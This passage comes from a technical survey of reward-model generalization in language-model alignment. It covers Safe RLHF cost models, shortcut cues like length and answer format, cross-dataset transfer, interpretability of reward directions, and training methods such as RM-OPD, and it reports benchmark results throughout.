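Another response to the conflict is to stop asking one score to represent both standards. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a method that trains a reward model r on labels for helpfulness and a second scorer, called a cost model, on labels for harm. A higher cost c means a more harmful response. Reinforcement learning then solves a constrained problem:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL, subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

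E is the average over prompts x and responses y, τ is the highest acceptable average cost, and the KL term penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. In practice, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and increases that multiple while the average cost is above τ.

People seem to label responses more consistently when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they made one overall choice. Some of the disagreement over the overall choice probably comes from people weighing the two standards differently.

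*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that language models trained with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness were more helpful and less harmful than those trained with a single preference. The models also differed in training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate scorers.

RewardBench includes the 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models from this line of work, known as Beaver. They test training on a single standard with a larger backbone and a different dataset. The last two rows use Anthropic's preference data.

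| Test (pairwise accuracy in %) | Beaver reward model (helpfulness) | Beaver cost model (harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 15.6 | 99.4 |
| XSTest, should answer | 78.8 | 35.2 |
| Chat | 81.8 | 61.7 |
| Code | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Mathematics | 8.7 | 46.5 |
| Anthropic helpfulness data | 57.2 | 54.6 |
| Anthropic harmlessness data | 38.0 | 67.8 |

The helpfulness model again tends to score harmful responses above harmless ones. This is partly by design, since its annotators were supposed to ignore harm, and a detailed answer to a dangerous request can be more helpful than a refusal. In the other direction, the reversal has mostly disappeared. The cost model scored 61.7% in Chat and 54.6% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, both above chance. Its two XSTest accuracies average 67.3%, so it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones better than the small harmless-only models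 did.

The cost model also outscored the helpfulness model on all four adversarial LLMBar sets, as the small models' results would suggest. But it was below chance on three of them, scoring as low as 28.3%. Harmlessness training doesn't reliably make a reward model robust to misleading responses, even if it leaves the model less vulnerable to them than helpfulness training does.

These scores cover training on helpfulness or safety alone, which the transfer matrix above lacked. Both models judged code somewhat better than chance, but this is weak evidence of transfer without a baseline for the backbone. The helpfulness model's 8.7% in mathematics looks like another reversal, though it may just score machine-written solutions higher. The small helpful-only models scored 71.6% on the same pairs, which is a good reason not to generalize from either dataset.

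The cost model's 35.2% accuracy on harmless prompts doesn't necessarily mean that a system using it would refuse too often. Pairwise accuracy measures whether the cost model gives the answer a lower cost than the refusal, but the constraint only requires the average cost to stay within a limit. If the limit is 0, an answer with a cost of −2 and a refusal with a cost of −4 are both acceptable, and the reward model can favour the answer. This requires costs with a meaningful zero, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how a cost model can learn such a zero by also comparing each response with a reference response.

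The same paper warns that a limit on average cost permits "safety compensation", in which very safe responses offset harmful ones. For example, costs of −5 and +3 average −1, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* doesn't formally guarantee that the trained language model will meet the limit, and proposes a constraint that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response. All of these methods depend on a cost model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

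## Does a reward model recognize quality or follow cues tied to its training data?

A reward model can score well in one domain by relying on a cue that fails in another, as the harmlessness-only models did by favoring refusals. To test for this, researchers change something that shouldn't affect a judgment of quality, such as the source of the data or the wording of the responses, and measure how far accuracy falls.

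### A toy model of a shortcut cue

Suppose a reward model has seen only chat pairs in which the better answer was also longer, and that training left it with this score:

score = 1.0 × correctness + 0.8 × length

Suppose a reward model gives an answer 1.0 point for being correct and 0.8 points for every 100 words. In a typical chat pair, the correct answer is 100 words longer than the wrong one, so it scores 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 points higher. In a mathematics pair where the correct answer is 100 words shorter, it still scores 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 points higher. If it is 200 words shorter, the difference is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the wrong answer scores higher. This happens whenever the correct answer is more than 125 words shorter.

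Chat accuracy can't reveal this fault, because a reward model with weights of 1.0 on correctness and 0 on length would also score 100% on the same pairs. The flawed model even has a lower training loss. Its Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.15, from a reward difference of 1.8, while the other model's is 0.31, from a difference of 1.0. Only pairs in which the correct response is the shorter one can distinguish the two models.

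The flawed model recognizes correctness but also follows a cue, and which one determines its choice depends on the test pairs. Real reward models behave similarly. The leading models on RM-Bench in 2024 fell below chance when the wrong response had the more elaborate style, and CodeScaler scored some long, incorrect programs above short, correct ones.

The same cue can also predict preference in one dataset and rejection in another. Le and colleagues found that the preferred response was the longer one in 56 to 59% of pairs in three helpfulness datasets but only 34 to 43% in three harmlessness datasets. Always choosing the longer response would therefore be slightly better than guessing on the helpfulness data but worse on the harmlessness data.

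### Instruction following or familiar text?

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest early study of this question in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They tested whether reward models learn to judge if a response follows the instruction, or learn to detect something that merely tends to accompany following it. In each of their 69 tests, they trained a reward model on about 650 examples from one dataset and tested it on another. They built the reward models mainly on LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta.

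Many of the tests differ greatly from the training data in subject or difficulty. A reward model trained on Python problems scored 84% on US history questions (the paper also gives this figure as 90%). Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, scored 75% on much harder ones. These results look like good evidence that reward models can recognize quality across subjects and levels of difficulty.

In other tests, the instruction conflicts with the usual signs of a good answer. For example, some prompts ask for a wrong answer, and others offer the responder $100 to disobey. The table shows several results for narrowly trained models. The middle column gives the accuracy of choosing the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one that is more predictable to the backbone. This rule needs no reward training. The last column shows how well the backbone can do after training on the target task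 itself.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Lower-perplexity rule (%) | After training on the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8 | 40.7 | 93.9 |
| Code | Requests for wrong answers to science questions | 42.4 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6 | 48.3 | 91.9 |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4 | 13.8 | 100.0 |
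| Visual puzzles | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2 | 36.8 | 100.0 |
| Visual puzzles | A test of sycophancy | 94.4 | 51.6 | 96.8 |

The backbone could learn all of these tasks, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failures. The code-trained model did well on history but fell below chance when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. It had apparently learned to prefer answers that are true or sound right, regardless of the instruction. Narrow training sometimes transfers well even to a test designed to expose poor generalization, as in the last row.

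Across all 69 tests, the LLaMA-30B reward models chose the response that followed the instruction 66% of the time, but they chose the response with lower perplexity (higher likelihood) under the backbone model 70% of the time. Larger backbones improved accuracy when the subject changed but not, on average, in the tests designed to expose a particular mistake.

Clymer and colleagues doubt that the models learned low perplexity itself as a shortcut. If they had, they should have relied on it more after training on data where that shortcut worked well, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. The researchers suggest that training most easily picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

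A reward model could transfer well between domains by following a single cue that works in all of them, without recognizing quality or learning separate cues for each. For example, answers that resemble familiar text tend to be correct in history, code and mathematics. A reward model that favoured such answers would transfer well between all three without checking whether the answers were true.

In one test that closely resembles the toy model, the preferred response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in evaluation. Clymer and colleagues then moved some of the evaluation-style examples into the training data. In most of the shifts they tried, six such examples out of 650 changed the result completely. With length, the model kept misjudging the evaluation pairs even when 10% of its training examples contradicted the cue. Its training loss was close to zero, so it may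 have memorized the exceptions and continued to favor shorter responses elsewhere. If current models behave the same way, a few counterexamples won't remove a length bias.

That remains uncertain, because no later study appears to have repeated these tests on newer backbones.

### Confidence on unfamiliar text

Clymer and colleagues changed the prompts and responses together, while LeVine, Pikus and colleagues also changed them separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They took a small reward model that scores summaries of English texts and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

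They measured calibration as well as accuracy. A reward model's confidence in a verdict is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the response it prefers. Calibration error sorts the verdicts into M groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_m / n) · | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

where n_m of the n verdicts fall in group m. If a model is 80% confident in a group of verdicts but only 60% of them are right, that group has a gap of 20 points.

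| Prompt | Summary | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 |

Unfamiliar summaries hurt the model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries at random. When the summaries were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, leaving the model overconfident. When they were almost entirely garbled, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. Mild unfamiliarity is therefore more dangerous for anyone relying on the scores, because the model's confidence doesn't fall enough to reflect the drop in accuracy.

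Even random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. The prompt in this task contains the text to be summarized, which is needed to judge whether a summary is faithful. A reward model that loses little accuracy when that text is replaced with noise must score many summaries without relying on it, perhaps by their fluency or length. This is evidence that reward models follow cues rather than recognize quality, although the study tested only one small model and varied the language, not the domain.

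LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the reward model's scores, assuming that both responses in an unfamiliar pair tend to score low. The method ranked a translated pair as less familiar than an English one about 73% of the time when only the summaries were translated, and 63% of the time when only the prompts were translated. Chance is 50%, so a warning system based on this method would miss many unfamiliar pairs.

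### Different datasets with the same aim

Le and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when the dataset changes but the aim doesn't. They used three datasets of helpfulness preferences (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three of harmlessness preferences (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

Their experiments concern weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. This serves as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems whose work they can't fully check. The procedure has four steps:

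1. A small reward model, the teacher, trains on half of one dataset with its original labels.
2. The teacher labels the other half, giving each pair a probability that one response is better.
3. A larger reward model, the student, trains only on the teacher's labels.
4. Both models judge held-out pairs from the source dataset and from the other two datasets with the same aim.

In one set of runs the teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student 8 billion, both from the Llama family. The other used Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion. Two measures compare student with teacher:

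source gain = student's accuracy on the source − teacher's accuracy on the source

transfer gain = student's accuracy on the target − teacher's accuracy on the target

A transfer gain of zero means that the student's extra capacity brought no benefit on the new dataset, though the student may still do better than chance there. The table shows cases where the source gain was positive but the transfer gain was small or negative.

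| Student and training method | Source | Source gain (points) | Target | Transfer gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | UltraFeedback | +1.7 | Anthropic Helpful | +0.6 |
| Llama, plain | Anthropic Harmless | +3.1 | RAIL | 0.0 |
| Qwen, plain | Anthropic Harmless | +1.5 | RAIL | +0.5 |
| Qwen, with a bonus for confident predictions | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.2 | Anthropic Harmless | −0.4 |
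| Qwen, with representation anchoring (see the next section) | HelpSteer3 | +0.3 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.6 |

For some pairs of datasets, success on the source dataset can hide failure elsewhere, as Le and colleagues conclude, but these pairs aren't typical. Across all 24 combinations with the plain method, the average transfer gain was 2.4 points, twice the average source gain of 1.2. No student trained with this method scored more than 0.04 points below its teacher on a new dataset. Several of the gains in the table are too small to distinguish from zero because the tests contained roughly 1,000 to 2,300 pairs.

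The experiments contain better evidence of a transfer problem in the models that Le and colleagues trained only for comparison. These were the same 8-billion-parameter backbones, trained on the original labels with no weak teacher involved. The results for Llama on the helpfulness datasets form a small transfer matrix within one domain:

| Trained on (accuracy in %) | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
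|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 | 71.3 | 77.3 |

A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored nearly 12 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than a model trained on Anthropic's own data. Across both model families and both aims, training on another dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points. Replacing the original labels with the teacher's lowered the plain students' scores by only another 1.2 points, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset rather than from weak supervision.

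That average combines a mean shortfall of 8.4 points for helpfulness with one of only 2.0 points for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is low partly because, on PKU-SafeRLHF, reward models trained on the other two harmlessness datasets beat those trained on its own data by 3 to 7 points. Excluding PKU-SafeRLHF as a target raises the harmlessness shortfall to 5.9 points, which is still smaller than the one for helpfulness.

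A loss of 8 points within helpfulness is as large as many of the differences between domains in the experiments above, so a similar loss between chat and code would not show that the drop was caused by the change of subject.

The loss doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models learned shortcuts. Anthropic's data records crowdworkers' choices between short replies, and the preferred replies average 56 tokens. HelpSteer3 has graded judgments from several annotators, and its preferred replies average 389 tokens. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. A reward model could learn exactly what HelpSteer3's annotators valued and still disagree with Anthropic's crowdworkers, because "helpful" meant something different to each group. A preference for length explains little of the loss, since the longer response wins about equally often in all three datasets. Le and colleagues acknowledge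 that too many things change at once to identify the cause.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

A more controlled approach changes only surface features of the pair and keeps its label. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench. Some are general, such as paraphrasing or adding typing errors, and others target one domain. In Python pairs, for example, the researchers shortened variable names and removed spaces in both programs without changing what the programs do. In a more adversarial version, they added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

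In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can tell them apart by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The format must have determined the model's choice on at least a fifth of the pairs. An accuracy of 73% is still well above chance, so the model may also recognize correct mathematics to some extent, or it may follow other cues, such as the difference between human and machine writing.

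All ten models in the main comparison were brittle, including seven scalar and three generative ones. The scalar model that scored highest on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. A separate experiment gives results by domain for a reward model that the researchers trained on HelpSteer2, a collection of open-ended conversations:

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy (%) | After transformations (%) | Drop, all transformations (points) | Drop, paraphrase only (points) |
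|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning (code and mathematics) | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 4.9 |

Reasoning had the largest overall drop, but some transformations, including the hostile comments and the swapped formats, applied only to that category. Paraphrasing is a fairer comparison because it applied to every category, and under it Safety dropped the most and Reasoning the least. Refusals often use stock phrases, so a paraphrase may remove the wording that the reward model relies on. It may also change the meaning slightly, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and they weren't fully checked.

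Wu and colleagues then trained a second reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For each response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase ỹ, they minimized

( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The drop in Chat fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points. More surprisingly, the drop in Reasoning fell from 20.7 to 15.8, although the training data was not designed to cover code or mathematics. At least part of the sensitivity to wording must therefore be common to several domains, and so must part of its cure. Safety benefited less: its drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but only because accuracy on the original pairs fell by more than accuracy on the transformed ones.

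### When the right answer depends on the user

A good reward model should ignore changes in a prompt's wording unless they change what the user wants. *RMGAP*, by Zhou and Li (2026), tests whether reward models respond when the user wants something different. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The language models then wrote four versions of the prompt, each best answered by a different response. In one task about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition calls for a terse, formal response, while a request to explain the term at a workshop for teenagers calls for a longer, more casual one.

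In this design, for any two responses, one prompt favours the first and another favours the second. A reward model that ignored the prompt and ranked responses by a fixed standard of quality would be right for exactly one of the two prompts. It would score 50% on pairs and 25% when choosing from four responses, however sensible the standard was. Any accuracy above those levels must come from using the prompt.

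| Reward model (pairwise accuracy in %) | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, scalar | 65.1 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a verifier, generative | 70.9 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 56.4 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 55.0 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model and uses that model's own probabilities as scores. Reasoning was the hardest domain for scalar and DPO models, while writing was the hardest for generative models, perhaps because writing responses are the longest, at 1,454 tokens on average. The best of the 24 models chose the right response from four only 49.3% of the time.

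Zhou and Li verified that the solutions in Reasoning were correct, so the responses differ only in style. The weak results there therefore don't show that reward models are poor at checking mathematics or code. Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and code leave less room for style, which makes the four responses harder to tell apart. In Safety, all of the prompts are harmless and none of the responses is a refusal, so this part of the benchmark doesn't test how reward models judge harmful requests.

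Zhou and Li also paraphrased each prompt twice and checked whether the ranking of the four responses stayed the same. The best scalar model in the table kept its ranking for 58% of prompts. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote out a full ranking, the ranking stayed the same for only 1.6% of prompts, compared with 16.3% for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. High consistency isn't always good, though, because a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. The two DPO models come closest to this, keeping their rankings for 56 to 59% of prompts but choosing the right response only 30 to 31% of the time.

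A reward model that recognizes quality across domains would have to recognize whether a response does what the prompt asked. In *RMGAP*, reward models only partly succeed at this in every domain. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so real users' preferences might be easier or harder for reward models to follow.

### Is there a direction for quality inside the models?

If one internal feature predicted quality in every domain, the shared-quality hypothesis would have direct support. A scalar reward model always appears to have such a feature. Its score is

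r = w · h + b

where h is the final internal vector, w is the weight vector of the scoring head and b is a constant. Every verdict in every domain depends on how far h lies along the one direction w. But this is true by construction, even for a model that knows only a list of unrelated cues. What matters is which properties of a response move h along w.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied the direction w to the vectors at earlier layers to see where the preference forms. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, half of the final score difference had appeared about 90% of the way through the network for helpfulness and safety pairs, 91% for correctness and 93% for verbosity. Because verbosity follows the same pattern as the other categories, the result can't distinguish a sense of quality from a cue, though the similar depths could reflect a common late stage of judgment. In a second reward model,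 ArmoRM, the average depths ranged from 64% to 78%, and the depth varied widely between pairs.

Nadaf also tested whether the components that contribute most along the reward direction w have the largest effect on the score. He replaced each component's activity on one response with its activity on the other and measured the change in score. Ranking components by this change did not agree with ranking them by their contribution along w. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.03 in ArmoRM and −0.26 in the Skywork model. A feature that lines up with the reward direction may therefore have little effect on the score, so studies that report only such alignment deserve caution.

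An ordinary language model provides some evidence of a general feature. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current attempt is going well. They wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant must guess a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as "include a dash". To find the direction, they subtracted the average internal vector just before the assistant satisfied the rule from the average just after. The direction separated "before" from "after" almost perfectly for rules not used to build it.

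The direction also carried over to other tasks. On competition mathematics, it separated answers in which the model had high confidence from those in which it had low confidence. Shifting the model's internal vectors along the direction made the model less likely to backtrack, so the direction affects behaviour. On 225 programming problems, correct programs tended to lie further along the direction than corrupted versions.

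The programming result is less impressive than it first appears, because replacing variable names with single letters lowered the value more clearly than real bugs did. That change makes a program harder to read but doesn't stop it working. The direction seems to track whether code looks coherent and familiar more than whether it is correct, much as Clymer and colleagues' reward models gave higher scores to predictable text.

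Preference training can also attach an arbitrary cue to the same direction, and this shared internal feature can evidently spread a meaningless preference to an unrelated task. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 models to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The share of tests in which that word lay furthest along the direction rose from 21% to 36%. When the researchers told some of these models to use the word in variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when pushed toward higher confidence.

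Other attempts to find general directions have had mixed success. Le and colleagues froze a student model trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to its internal vectors using HelpSteer3's original labels. The classifier scored 71.1% on HelpSteer3 and 69.3% on UltraFeedback but only 55.1% on Anthropic Helpful. The direction learned from one helpfulness dataset therefore separated good from bad responses almost as well in a second dataset, but barely did so in a third.

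Clymer and colleagues also tried scoring responses along a direction found by subtracting the average internal vector for bad responses from the average for good ones. On their 15 hardest tests, this method beat the lower-perplexity rule by 12% of what the backbone could achieve. Ordinary fine-tuning beat the rule by 4%, and the maximum possible margin was about 48%. The method was less accurate than fine-tuning on familiar data, at 86% compared with 94%. Using what the backbone already represents may therefore transfer better than retraining it, but the method was near or below chance on six of the 15 tests.

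Researchers can also break a reward model's internal vectors into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each vector from a few active components. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find features that differ between preferred and rejected responses and that GPT-4o rates as relevant to safety. Because the method selects features using safety data, it can't by itself show whether those features also affect how the model scores code or chat. The ablation experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness neurons, which found both overlap and conflict, come closer to answering that question.

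Such features can be easy to mislabel. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward ones are also longer, so a feature labeled "good reasoning" may instead indicate that the solution is finished. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that shared directions may order a model's internal states by the probability the model gives an answer, rather than by a concept such as truth. If so, a supposed quality direction might reflect a preference for likely answers.

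### Which hypothesis do the findings favour?

The code-trained model's success on history questions and the students' continued advantage on new datasets give some support to the shared-quality hypothesis. The wider benefits of training on chat paraphrases also show that domains have something in common. But none of these results requires a model to recognize quality. A preference for fluent, familiar text across domains would produce the first two, and sensitivity to wording across domains would produce the third.

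The swapped answer formats and the persistent length rule favour the separate-cues hypothesis, because in both cases the reward model relied on a feature found in only one set of pairs. The losses between helpfulness datasets fit either hypothesis, since annotators with different standards would cause them even if the model learned perfectly. The *RMGAP* results also fit either hypothesis, because a reward model could recognize good answers in general and still miss what a particular user wanted.

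A useful experiment would train a reward model on one domain, using pairs in which familiarity doesn't predict which response is better, and then test it on another domain. Clymer and colleagues came close when they trained on additional datasets in which the lower-perplexity response was usually wrong. The reward models' accuracy on new tasks was then no longer linked to the accuracy of always choosing the lower-perplexity response, so the choice of training pairs can weaken this cue. However, some of those datasets were very narrow and contained other cues the models could learn.

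CodeScaler and AceCodeRM were trained on pairs of programs written by the same language model, which may have had a similar effect. But nobody has compared such pairs with pairs whose programs came from different sources while keeping the domain and backbone fixed.

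## Which training methods make a reward model's judgment broader?

Reward models often learn cues that work only on data like their training pairs. Developers have tried to prevent this by mixing domains in the training data, limiting how far training changes the backbone, training the model to represent two domains similarly, and having the model write an assessment before it scores. Most of these methods help somewhat, but researchers have usually tested them on new datasets from domains in the training data, which is easier than judging a domain absent from training.

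### Mixing domains

The usual way to build a generalist is to train on every domain at once. Su and colleagues extend their gradient formula to this case. If domain d has weight λ_d in the mixture, one small training step changes the loss on domain e by approximately

ΔLₑ ≈ −η [ λₑ ‖gₑ‖² + Σ λ_d ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩ ]

where the sum covers all the other domains. The first term in the brackets is the progress from domain e's own data, and it always lowers the loss. As before, another domain's data helps if the inner product is positive.

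An extra domain can slow learning even without a conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematics has ‖g‖² = 1 and an inner product of 0.4 with code. If each domain has a weight of 1/2, the bracket for mathematics is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Adding safety, with an inner product of −0.5, and giving each domain a weight of 1/3 lowers the bracket to (1 + 0.4 − 0.5)/3 = 0.3. Even if the safety gradient were unrelated to mathematics, the bracket would fall to 0.47, because mathematics has less weight in each step. Longer training can make up for this dilution, but a conflict is harder to fix.

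Su and colleagues tested mixtures of training pairs on their DeepSeek backbone, the one that improved at judging code after training on mathematics alone. Adding code pairs to the mathematics pairs raised mathematics accuracy from 83.9% to 84.7% on average over four benchmarks. Adding safety pairs as well raised safety accuracy by 19 points but lowered mathematics accuracy by 2.96 points, or by 1.34 points on RewardBench alone.

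The loss could be due to chance, because two of Su and colleagues' models with apparently identical mathematics training differed by about three points. The results are more convincing with their other backbone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the model trained on all three domains averaged 63.9% on the same four mathematics tests, compared with 73.7% for the mathematics specialist. They attribute such gaps partly to conflicting gradients, but they compare accuracies rather than gradients, so dilution may explain some of the difference.

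Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that adding adversarial safety pairs to a scalar reward model's general training set lowered general accuracy by more than it raised safety accuracy on their internal tests. They then kept only the safety pairs that an earlier version of the model had already judged correctly, and safety improved with almost no loss elsewhere. This filter takes little compute, but it discards the pairs the model could have learned the most from, along with any that were mislabeled.

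### Training specialists and combining them

RM-OPD, the method that Su and colleagues propose, keeps the domains apart during the first stage of training and combines them afterward. It relies on distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to each token. The procedure has five parts:

1. Three copies of the backbone train separately on mathematics, code and safety pairs, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. Their weights then stay fixed.
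2. A fourth copy, the student, receives pairs from all three domains and writes eight judgments of each pair.
3. The specialist for that domain calculates the probability q that it would have given to each token in the student's judgment. The training signal is log q − log p, where p is the student's own probability. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.6, the signal is 1.1 and the token becomes more likely. If q is 0.02, the signal is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely.
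4. The specialist also sees written criteria for its domain, which the student does not. The mathematics criteria include solving the problem before comparing the responses, and not treating length as a sign of correctness.
5. A correction balances the domains. Mathematics judgments are long and supplied 63% of the student's tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. To give each domain a third of the total weight, the method multiplies each signal by the target share divided by the actual share. With these figures, the multipliers would be about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.

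The specialists give a signal for every token, so they can correct a bad argument even when it reaches the right verdict. The table shows average accuracy over four tests per domain with the DeepSeek backbone.

| Training domains | Method | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Backbone alone | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| One each | Separate specialists | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
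| Mathematics | Ordinary training | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| | RM-OPD | 84.1 | 68.9 | 56.1 |
| Mathematics and code | Mixing | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| | RM-OPD | 87.0 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| All three | Mixing | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| | RM-OPD | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

RM-OPD's advantage in mathematics grows from 0.2 points with one domain to 2.3 with two and 4.3 with three, as we would expect if its main benefit is to reduce interference. Over all 16 tests in the paper, it improved on mixing by 3.3 points with one backbone and 4.0 with the other (4.60% and 5.55% in relative terms). On average, the student beat the separate specialists with the DeepSeek backbone (76.1% to 75.1%) but not with Qwen (75.4% to 77.4%).

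Separating the domains is only part of the reason RM-OPD beats mixing by 3.3 points on the 12 tests in the table. RM-OPD scores 1.7 points lower without the written criteria and 1.9 points lower without domain balancing. The mixed model had neither, so adding them might have closed some of the gap. The benefit of balancing is uncertain, because most of the 3.4-point drop in code accuracy without it came from a test with only 73 pairs.

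Results on chat and writing, which were absent from training, are uneven. On RM-Bench's chat prompts with matched styles, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the backbone and 58.1% for mixing. These gaps amount to only a few prompts. When picking the best of several responses, RM-OPD beat mixing by 5.3 points in creative writing and 6.8 in professional writing. But when choosing between two creative writing responses, it scored 2.8 points lower than mixing.

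The method requires training four models instead of one. The specialists must use the same token vocabulary as the student and make their token probabilities available, which rules out many commercial models. The student can also inherit a specialist's mistakes. A prompt that involves two domains goes to only one specialist. Su and colleagues tested the method only on 7-billion-parameter models.

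### Keeping the backbone's representations

Even a reward model that trains on one dataset might judge others well if it kept more of what its backbone learned in pretraining. Early in training, updates from the untrained scoring head can distort useful features in the backbone. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the original output layer beside the scoring head. The model then minimizes

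loss = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_text

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss and α sets the balance. In the simplest version, L_text falls as the output layer gives a higher probability to the preferred response. Both layers use the same internal vectors, which must therefore remain useful for writing text as well as for scoring it.

The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter backbone trained on 400,000 general preference pairs. HHH-Alignment tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

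| Training method (accuracy in %) | Held-out pairs from the training collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only a scoring head, backbone frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary reward training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Added text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The added loss improved accuracy by 1.1 points on familiar data, 6.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. With only 40,000 training pairs, the gains on these two unfamiliar datasets were larger, at 8.4 and 3.9 points. Compared with the frozen backbone, ordinary training improved accuracy by 8.3 points on familiar data but only 1.7 on MT-Bench, so much of what it adds may be specific to its dataset.

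Later results for this method are mixed. Wu and Choudhury (2025) used it as a baseline in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. When they trained on scores for fragments of student essays and tested on whole essays, the added loss raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56. But with only ten labeled safety examples, it lowered average accuracy by about 10 points. Yang and colleagues had found the method most useful when data was scarce, but ten examples may be too few for the added loss to work.

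Le and colleagues constrain the internal vectors directly. Their method, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the backbone during training and penalizes the reward model for moving away from it. For a response y with n tokens, the distance is

D(x, y) = (1 / nd) Σ ‖hₜ − hₜ⁰‖²

where hₜ is the reward model's final-layer vector at token t, hₜ⁰ is the frozen copy's vector, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The full loss for a pair of responses a and b is

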